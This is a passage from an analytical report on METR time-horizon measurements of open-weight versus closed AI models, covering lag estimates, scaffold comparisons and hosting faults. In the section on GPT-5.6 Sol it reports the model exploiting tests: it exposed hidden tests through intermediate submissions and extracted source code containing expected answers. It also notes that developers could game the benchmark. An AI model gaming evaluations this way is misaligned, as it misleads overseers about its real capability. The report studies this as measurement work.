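K2 Thinking's lag also depends on a near-tie. Its 58-minute horizon is two minutes longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so under the look-back rule the first closed models to match it are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025. The lag is then 204 days, or 6.7 months. If K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are really level, the first match is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, and the lag is 255 days, or 8.4 months. On a smoothed frontier, K2 Thinking is only 7% of the way from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, which gives an interpolated lag of 8.3 months. K2 Thinking's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's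 15, so the lag on that measure is also 8.4 months.

If K2 Thinking's horizon is off by up to a factor of 1.5 relative to the closed models, the same margin as for R1-0528, it lies between 39 and 87 minutes. The look-back lag would be 11 months at 39 minutes and 6.7 months at 87 minutes. The lag gets no shorter than that because even an 87-minute horizon would not exceed o3's.

Interpolation puts the lag at a little over three months for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, nearly seven for R1-0528 in May, 7.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 8.3 for K2 Thinking. The last three are too close to rank, but each is about twice R1's lag or more, so METR's 2025 data lean towards a widening lag. K2 Thinking's lag may be overstated because METR ran the model through Novita AI, a commercial host, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

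Attention went to the comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released 13 days after K2 Thinking. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), METR estimated its horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the bottom of that range is above K2 Thinking's central estimate. There is little doubt that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was better, but its horizon could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6 times as long as K2 Thinking's.

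Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and widened the gap again. On the day K2 Thinking came out, the best closed horizon was GPT-5's, 2.4 times as long as K2 Thinking's. The ratio rose to 3.0 by 19 November and 5.0 by 24 November. Under the ratio rule, with horizons doubling every 109 days, those ratios correspond to gaps of 4.5, 5.6 and 8.3 months. Estimates of the "current gap" from early November and the end of the month could therefore differ by almost a factor of two and both be correct. The 4.5-month figure is the misleading one, because GPT-5 had already been out for three months when K2 Thinking was released. Adding those three months gives 7.5, close to the look-back result.

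### Whether the gap grows with task length

The ratio of two models' 50% horizons compares them at only one point on each curve. An open-weight model might keep up with a closed one on short tasks but do much worse on long ones. Comparing their 80% horizons, which describe shorter tasks, is a first check on this.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Ratio of 50% horizons | Ratio of 80% horizons |
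|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

If open-weight models did relatively worse on long tasks, the ratio at 50% should be larger than the ratio at 80%. It is larger for K2 Thinking, clearly so against Opus 4.5, but smaller for the other two models. The 80% ratios are also based on horizons of four to 32 minutes, mostly in the range where, according to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a large ratio can mean a small difference in ability. So the fitted curves don't establish a general pattern.

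The record on individual tasks is more telling, at least for K2 Thinking. A forum user, louismegatron, came upon it while arguing that Chinese models could match closed ones by simply running twice. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^n

METR's two horizons for K2 Thinking imply a 28% chance of success on a task as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon. Two independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 48%, close to the closed model's 50% on a single attempt. Matching Opus 4.5 at its own 50% horizon would take three attempts. K2 Thinking was also much cheaper per token, so on this reasoning a buyer could close most of the gap and still save money.

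Other users objected to the word "independent". A 28% success rate across tasks can mean a 28% chance on each task, or near-certain success on about a quarter of them and near-certain failure on the rest. Repeated attempts help only in the first case. louismegatron then checked METR's per-task results for tasks longer than an hour and found that K2 Thinking almost always failed beyond a certain length, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 still succeeded on some of the tasks. louismegatron conceded that the method was flawed and that repeating those tasks wouldn't help much, but still expected extra attempts to help on tasks within both models' reach.

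This is one person's reading of a chart that an AI model drew, and it covers few tasks, but it affects how to read the 58-minute figure. K2 Thinking's fitted curve implies success on 22% of four-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour ones. If the model actually failed nearly all tasks that long, the curve overstates its ability on the tasks where people most want to know the lag. *How to game the METR plot* says the original set had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes would lengthen a horizon noticeably. It adds that Kimi's or DeepSeek's developers could get those successes by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems like METR's.

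### What METR has measured since

Between K2 Thinking's entry on 19 November 2025 and the last one on 8 May 2026, METR added eight models to its log, all of them closed: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 task set in January 2026, and neither gpt-oss-120b nor K2 Thinking has a horizon on the new set.

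In that revision, METR skipped models far from the frontier, which makes sense for a chart of the frontier but leaves out the models needed to measure a lag. METR left out others because they needed large changes to the scaffold or were no longer publicly available. The second reason shouldn't apply to open-weight models, whose weights stay downloadable after a developer loses interest in them.

The change of tasks probably wouldn't have altered K2 Thinking's lag much, but it might have altered the ratio between its time horizon and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model closest to K2 Thinking, rose only from 56 minutes to about an hour, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's rose from 173 minutes to 237. If K2 Thinking's horizon had risen as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, it would still be slightly longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's would be 3.8 times as long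 as K2 Thinking's instead of three times.

METR attributes its patchy coverage mainly to limited capacity. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, often with restarts when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A model well behind the closed frontier will rarely be chosen for risk assessment. METR also states that it publishes a horizon for a public model whenever it has one it is confident in, so a missing entry is not evidence that a model did badly.

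METR's 1.1 tasks also can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it put the model's horizon at "likely at least 16 hours", so the ratio between that horizon and an open-weight model's is only a lower bound. An open-weight model with a four-hour horizon would be at least two doublings behind, but the exact gap would be unknown.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release in the summer of 2026, posed a worse measurement problem. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same scaffold. It sometimes used intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and once extracted source code with information about the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of 11.3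 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or nearly 20 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. Measuring how many doublings an open-weight model trails Sol therefore requires first deciding how to score those attempts.

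METR can still measure an open-weight model's look-back lag, which requires only that model's horizon and those of older closed models near it. The 1.1 tasks are adequate if the open-weight model's horizon is below 16 hours. The gap in the record is therefore due more to METR's priorities and capacity than to the limits of its method. The new tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues extend the scale upwards, but they don't make the old figures comparable with new ones. Finding K2 Thinking's place on a new task set requires running the model on those tasks.

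### Horizons predicted from other benchmarks

Some analysts fill the hole by calculating a horizon for a model METR hasn't tested. The usual input is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits from a model's results on many benchmarks. In its simplest form the method takes the models that have both an ECI and a METR horizon and fits a straight line:

log2(horizon) = a + b × ECI

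The analyst then uses the untested model's ECI to estimate its horizon. The calculation uses a logarithm because horizons grow by doubling while ECI rises by roughly equal steps. One such reconstruction, which Naam cites as an example of what's wrong with these charts, put the closed frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is beyond the 16-hour limit, so there was no reliable measurement on the 1.1 tasks to check it against.

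Where horizons predicted from other benchmarks can be checked against METR's measurements, the errors are large enough to matter. One reader's model put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 190 to 210 minutes, about a third below METR's estimate of 289. METR's later estimate on the 1.1 tasks was 320 minutes, closer to its first estimate than to the prediction.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. scaling01 (2026) initially had no ECI for K3, so *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* predicted one from K3's score on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That index runs from 0 to 100, while ECI has no upper limit, so a straight line fits the relationship between them badly. scaling01 therefore converted each index score *x*, written as a fraction, to ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which spreads out the scores near the ends of the scale and reduced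 the average error by 37%. The predicted ECI for K3 was 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

scaling01 later calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 directly from early benchmark results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The prediction had been 2.8 points too high. OpenAI's models gain about 14.3 points a year on scaling01's trend line, so the miss equals more than two months of progress, and the new 90% interval spans more than three and a half months. The prediction may have been too high because agent tests and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and K3 looked stronger on those than on the wider set of benchmarks behind its ECI. But this is only one model, and the miss was within the interval.

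Six and a half hours is a reasonable guess for K3's horizon, but only running the tasks would measure it. K3's preliminary ECI is just above that of GPT-5.3-Codex, to which METR gave a horizon of six and a half hours on the 1.1 tasks. If ECI determined horizons, K3's would be about the same. The first closed model that METR measured at six and a half hours or more was GPT-5.2, in December 2025, which makes K3's lag about seven months. But GPT-5.2's horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.3-Codex's. If K3's were slightly longer than GPT-5.2's, the first closed model to match it would be Claude Opus 4.6, and the lag would be a little over five months. METR's horizons also don't follow the order of release. GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5.3-Codex but has a shorter horizon, at five hours and 42 minutes.

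There is a deeper problem with using such predictions to measure a lag. If the same line supplies the horizons of both the open-weight and the closed models, the predicted horizons put the models in the same order as their ECI scores, so the look-back lag is just the ECI lag. The ratio rule fares no better. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes *a* and leaves

log2( closed horizon ÷ open horizon ) = b × ( closed ECI − open ECI )

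The ratio between the horizons is the ECI gap expressed in different units. Long tasks enter the calculation only through the line that converts ECI scores to hours, and that line is fitted mostly to closed models, so giving the result in hours makes it look like more direct evidence about long tasks than it is.

If open-weight models do worse on long tasks than their other scores suggest, the equation for their horizon needs an extra term: log2(horizon) = a + b × ECI − c, where *c* is the number of doublings they lose. With *c* equal to one, K3's horizon would be three and a quarter hours instead of six and a half. GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach three and a quarter hours on the 1.1 tasks, in August 2025, so K3's lag would be more than 11 months instead of about seven. A prediction that leaves out *c* gives a lag of about seven months whether or not open-weight models do worse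 on long tasks.

K2 Thinking's results are a reason not to assume that *c* is zero. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model outperformed closed models at agentic tasks, making hundreds of tool calls in sequence and reasoning between them. A prediction based on those results would have put its horizon near the closed frontier of November 2025, at two hours or more. On METR's tasks, however, it only matched a closed model more than eight months older. Open-weight models with both a measured horizon and an ECI could be used to estimate *c*, but the newest one in METR's log is K2 Thinking, and developers have trained heavily for agent work since then. Running K3 on the 1.1 tasks would be a better test. A horizon of either three or seven hours would be well within the range those tasks can measure.

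## Whether the scaffold changes the result: METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR measured horizons mostly with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe, but programmers more often run the same models in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR checked whether these products would have given longer horizons and found no significant difference for either of the two models it tried, both of them closed. The evidence for open-weight models comes from other groups' benchmarks, where changing the scaffold sometimes moves the gap between closed and open-weight models by more than ten points, but not consistently in one direction.

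### How the four scaffolds work

ReAct is the simplest of the four scaffolds. The model takes an action, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens.

Triframe adds three stages before each action. First, an adviser, a call to a language model, suggests a strategy. Several actors then propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe carries out the highest-rated one and repeats the cycle. METR first built Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

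Codex is close to ReAct, a single loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent is also a simple loop, but it can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model far longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens of every call to the model. The figure for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool, is 800. (Many papers call the scaffold a harness.)

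Anthropic and OpenAI have also tuned these products for their own models. METR hasn't tuned ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

### The critics' case and METR's earlier tests

Critics of METR's chart argue that the companies have put much more work into tuning their products than METR has put into its scaffolds, and that much of the improvement programmers noticed in late 2025 came from the products. If they are right, METR understates what the best closed models can do. It would also understate the lag, because a product tuned for Claude or GPT should help those models more than it helps DeepSeek or Kimi.

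Public leaderboards seem to support the critics. SWE-bench tests bug fixing in real software projects. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a model listed on its leaderboard with several scaffolds typically scores 15.6 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. But repeat entries of the same scaffold with the same model also differ, typically by 5.4 points. One scaffold went from 198 solved tasks to 314 with an unchanged model, so the name on a leaderboard entry doesn't show exactly what its developers ran.

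METR replied that it had already tried the products. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code in April 2025, and later Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and estimated a horizon of less than an hour, compared with two hours and 42 minutes in its own scaffold. The two runs used different sets of tasks, so the ratio between the two estimates is unreliable, but METR still expected Codex to do worse in a direct comparison. It suspected OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working.

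### The February 2026 experiment

METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. One of its researchers then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the newer task set. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, eight million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The researcher also made small changes to the software connecting Claude Code and Codex to METR's system, so that it showed the agent how many tokens it had left and retried requests that timed out.

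To find technical faults, the researcher read the transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's scaffold. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher re-scored those runs. An AI scanner checked every run for cheating, and the runs it flagged were then reviewed by hand.

METR compared the scaffolds with the same bootstrap method it uses for confidence intervals, and counted how often each product came out ahead:

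| Model | METR's scaffold | Product | Resamples in which the product had the longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The Opus 4.5 result is practically a tie, since two equally good scaffolds would each come out ahead about half the time. The GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, which was ahead in about 85% of resamples, but the usual two-sided test would require 97.5%.

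These percentages indicate which scaffold did better but give little information about how much better. When METR changed its selection of tasks in 2025, the ratio between two DeepSeek models' horizons shifted by a factor of nearly 1.4, so this experiment could easily have missed a 1.25-fold advantage for either scaffold. It is good evidence that Claude Code and Codex are not far better than METR's scaffolds on METR's tasks, but weak evidence that the scaffolds are equal.

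The transcripts suggest why the products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report to a user, offering, for example, to commit its changes, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that never printed the results. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its own tasks involve no human input.

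METR lists three main limitations:

- The products may need more tokens than METR's scaffolds. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising at the end of its budget, but a rerun with four times as many tokens barely changed the horizon.
- The connecting software was still rough. Prompts that discourage the agent from giving up early might help moderately.
- GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

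The last one allows for a large effect, because a doubling corresponds to more than four months of lag. METR's earlier test is some evidence against an effect that large, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is also a Codex model and did badly in the Codex scaffold.

METR also has preliminary horizons for Opus 4.5 in Triframe and GPT-5 in ReAct. Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which are the scaffolds METR used for them in the comparison. But in June 2025, METR ran all six DeepSeek and Qwen models in Triframe. If any of them would have done better in ReAct, METR's figures overstate how far that model trails.

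Tests of newer closed models mostly agree with METR's result. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), which covers 53 engineering tasks on software that runs AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in Codex, and Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code. For *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks, and Codex came sixth. But in *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

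### What a scaffold effect is worth in months

Suppose a new scaffold multiplies the closed model's horizon by *a* and the open-weight model's by *b*. The ratio rule then becomes

months behind = doubling time × [ log2( closed horizon ÷ open horizon ) + log2( a ÷ b ) ]

If *a* equals *b*, the last term is zero, so the lag would be correct even if METR's scaffolds understated every horizon by half. The table shows how many months an unequal effect adds to the lag if it favours the closed model, or subtracts if it favours the open-weight model.

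| Advantage to one side | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.25 times | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 times | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

Under the look-back rule, the effect of a better scaffold on the lag depends on how fast the closed frontier was rising when it passed the open-weight model's level. Kimi K2 Thinking had a horizon of 58 minutes. If a better scaffold had raised it by a factor of 1.25, to about 73 minutes, its interpolated lag would have fallen from 8.3 months to 7.6. That 0.7-month drop is half of what the table gives for a doubling time of 4.3 months, because the closed frontier rose from 56 minutes to 94 in 51 days.

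Most scaffold tests report the percentage of tasks solved. On a METR curve of typical slope, doubling the horizon raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points on tasks the agent solves about half the time. A five-point advantage therefore corresponds to about 1.4 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Near 0% or 100%, each point corresponds to more months. This conversion is a rough guide at best for other benchmarks, whose mix of task difficulty varies.

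### Early tests on open-weight models

In mid-2025, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored much higher with one scaffold than with another. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reported that it solved 33% of the benchmark's bug-fixing tasks with Epoch AI's tools. DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained much less from a custom scaffold, going from 62.3% to 70.2%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 29 points to 13 when each model's higher score is used instead of its lower one.

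This is weaker evidence than it looks that a poor choice of scaffold exaggerates the lag, because Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps and has no loop in which the model decides what to do next. R1-0528 did better when it didn't have to work as an agent. A fixed sequence can work for small bug fixes, which mostly follow the same pattern, but it's hard to see how it would work for METR's long, varied tasks. Brand and Denain also noticed that some models often failed to call the tools at all, and that developers train their models for some scaffolds more than others.

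In a later newsletter on the difficulties of benchmarking, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5, a closed model, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. It concluded that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. If these are percentage points, and a tester picked the worst scaffold for both models, K2 Thinking would lose four points more than GPT-5, or a little over a month by the rough conversion above. METR had also measured both models, and K2 Thinking's lag on its tasks was about eight months, so the scaffold would explain only a small part of that lag.

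### Newer models in the same scaffolds

Li and colleagues provide the most direct test. In October 2026 they reported results for two closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra) and three open-weight ones (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run in the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4 consists of hard command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each, TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, and ALE-CLI covers professional workflows. Li and colleagues ran each model through its own developer's service to keep the host from affecting the results. The table gives the gap in points between the highest-scoring closed model and the highest-scoring open-weight model in each scaffold.

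| Scaffold | Best closed, Terminal-Bench 4 | Best open-weight, Terminal-Bench 4 | Gap | Gap on TUA-Bench | Gap on ALE-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Opus 5, 57.1% | GLM-5.3, 41.3% | 15.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | GPT-6 Astra, 52.4% | GLM-5.3, 42.9% | 9.5 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Pi | GPT-6 Astra, 60.3% | GLM-5.3, 31.7% | 28.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| openJiuwen | GPT-6 Astra, 54.0% | GLM-5.3, 41.3% | 12.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
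| Each model's best, including Codex and Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra, 60.3% | GLM-5.3, 42.9% | 17.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Closed models lead in every row, but on Terminal-Bench 4 the gap is three times as large in Pi as in DeepSeek Harness. If the scores followed METR's typical curve, the smaller gap would correspond to a lag of just under three months and the larger to about eight and a half. Two groups testing the same models, one only in Pi and the other only in DeepSeek Harness, could therefore report lags that differ by more than five months.

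Some of the differences come from specific failures recorded in the run logs. Pi gives the model four basic tools and sets no time limit on commands. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, but 34 runs by various models hung on a command that never finished. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required text, and OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs across the benchmarks, nearly all with a score of zero. Testing Kimi K3 only in OpenHands would therefore badly underestimate its ability. On Terminal-Bench 4, it solved 11% of tasks in OpenHands and 29% in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

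The scaffold also affects closed models' scores. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 fell from 57% in OpenHands to 30% in Pi, the largest drop among the five models. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 in Pi, so an open model would have led there if Opus 5 had been the only closed model in the study.

Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences are due to chance. Liu and Han measured how much results vary by chance by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and six models from Chinese developers on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%. With so few tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Li and colleagues had 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, so their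 larger differences are probably real, but they can't distinguish a gap of 9.5 points from one of 12.7.

Liu and Han still found some scaffold effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode, an open-source coding product, than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when it hits the length limit mid-response. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. For Opus 5.5, all three scaffolds were within two tasks of one another on that set. On a larger set, Claude Code led by about two points, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

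### Whether open-weight models are more sensitive

Several studies find that scores vary more between scaffolds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Yao and colleagues found that the best and worst of seven scaffolds differ by 5.0 to 6.6 points for the three closed models. The gap is 5.1 to 9.5 points for six of the seven open-weight models and 39 points for the other, Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores generally varied less. This fits Epoch AI's view that weakness, rather than openness, makes a model sensitive to its scaffold. Open-weight models are weaker on average, so they are affected more often.

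Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *RoadmapBench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build everything added in a new version of a real software package, typically about 3,700 lines of changes. They ran 11 models in both OpenHands and Terminus 2, a neutral test scaffold in which the agent sends its commands in batches.

| Model | Type | Solved in OpenHands | Solved in Terminus 2 |
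|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 39.1% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 14.8% | 15.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Open-weight | 10.4% | 4.3% |

The Claude models each solved one fewer of the 115 tasks in Terminus 2, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved nine fewer, which lowered its success rate from 18.3% to 10.4%. On METR's typical curve, a drop of that size at such low success rates would mean that the model's horizon had halved, adding more than four months to its lag.

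But the gap between Opus 4.7 and the *best* open-weight model narrowed from 20.8 points to 17.4, because GLM-5.1 did slightly better in Terminus 2. When a test includes several open-weight models, a scaffold that suits one badly may suit another. The scaffold should therefore affect estimates of how far the group trails the closed frontier less than it affects the estimate for any single model. This helps METR's estimates little after mid-2025, because its record for that period includes only two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking.

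Other results point the opposite way. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks in Claude Code but only 70% in Codex. The open-weight GLM-5.1 stayed between 78% and 79% in all four scaffolds. Opus 4.8 was 14 points ahead of GLM-5.1 in Claude Code and eight points behind it in Codex. Few people would run Opus 4.8 in Codex, a rival company's product, but the result shows that a strong closed model can also be sensitive to its scaffold.

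The best open-weight models' scores can also vary very little between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. Scaffolds accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for models and 32% for tasks. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for differences. On Terminal-Bench 4, where these two models failed most tasks, their scores varied by 11 and 17 points between scaffolds.

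Two other studies are less conclusive. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares general-purpose scaffolds with specialised ones on several benchmarks. But according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard didn't test its 54 models and 13 scaffolds in every combination, so its results only partly separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested every combination on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, but with only two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. Changing the scaffold shifted success rates by zero to eight percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance.

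Open-weight models' scores vary somewhat more with the scaffold on average, mainly because more of these models are weak, and no scaffold consistently favours either side. When one open-weight model is tested in one scaffold, the estimated lag could plausibly be off by a few months in either direction. The errors aren't quite symmetrical, because a scaffold that a model can't operate properly lowers its score far more than a well-matched one raises it. Testers can avoid most of the large losses by trying two or three scaffolds and keeping each model's best result.

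Better scaffolds might not shrink the gap on long tasks. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On ordinary bug fixes, the weaker models gained most from the elaborate scaffold. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the stronger models could reliably use the extra tools and planning. If the same holds between closed and open-weight models, better scaffolds would narrow the gap on short bug fixes and widen it on long tasks.

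## Hosts, token budgets and tuning effort: how open models can be under-measured

A tester reaches a closed model through its developer's own service, so the people who built the model also configured the software that runs it. An open-weight model usually runs on another company's servers, which may be set up badly. Such faults lower only the open-weight model's score and so exaggerate its lag. A small token budget or hurried elicitation also exaggerates the lag if the closed models got more tokens or more careful elicitation. For the leading open-weight models of 2026, a typical host lowers accuracy by only a percent or two, though the worst lower it by a quarter. METR's 2025 measurements are less certain, because badly configured hosts were common at the time.

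### Where a host can go wrong

Between the weights and the answer, a host can introduce errors at several points:

- Many hosts round the weights to 8 or 4 bits each, which saves memory and speeds up replies. Engineers call this quantization, and careless rounding makes the model less accurate.
- A chat template turns the conversation and the list of available tools into the single string of text that the model reads, with special markers between the parts. The model has learned one exact format, and a missing marker can derail it.
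- A model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format, and the host's parser has to find the call in that text. A parser that is too strict throws away valid calls.
- Hosts limit how much a model can read and how much it can write in one reply. A reasoning model that hits the output limit stops before it reaches an answer.
- Overloaded hosts refuse requests or let them time out. If the tester counts these as wrong answers, the model gets the blame.

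These faults affect long agent runs more than short tests. If a host causes one tool call in 200 to fail, a model's score on a test of single calls drops by half a percentage point, but an agent that makes 200 calls has only a 37% chance of finishing without a failed call (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). Agents recover from many failed calls, so the real loss is smaller, but faults that barely change short-test scores can still noticeably lower scores on long tasks.

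### The checks on Kimi K2

The best-documented case is Kimi K2. Its developer, Moonshot AI, built a public test because the model's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test replays a fixed set of conversations, each with its tool definitions, on a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier* in the documentation for the testing toolkit EvalScope. The comparison covers whether the model called a tool and what the call contained.

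In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the test's 4,000 requests on vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to run models. The first attempt produced about a sixth as many valid tool calls as Moonshot's service.

| | Moonshot's own service | vLLM, first attempt | vLLM after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
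| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

Most of the failures came from the prompt. Kimi's template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the serving program sets an option. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only the options that a template's code lists by name, and Kimi's code didn't list this one. Without the marker, K2 continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a data structure that the template printed into the prompt as stray text. And when K2 labelled a call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", the parser crashed and discarded the call.

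After the fixes, K2 on vLLM called tools about as often as on Moonshot's service, but 24% of its calls were still invalid. Some called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with the Enforcer, a component that restricts what the model can write. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

The Enforcer isn't part of K2's weights, which makes it less clear which score is correct. A test run on Moonshot's service measures the weights plus some of Moonshot's engineering, which anyone who downloads K2 has to rebuild. Moonshot's service is still the fairer standard for comparison with closed models, because their developers also run them with their own software.

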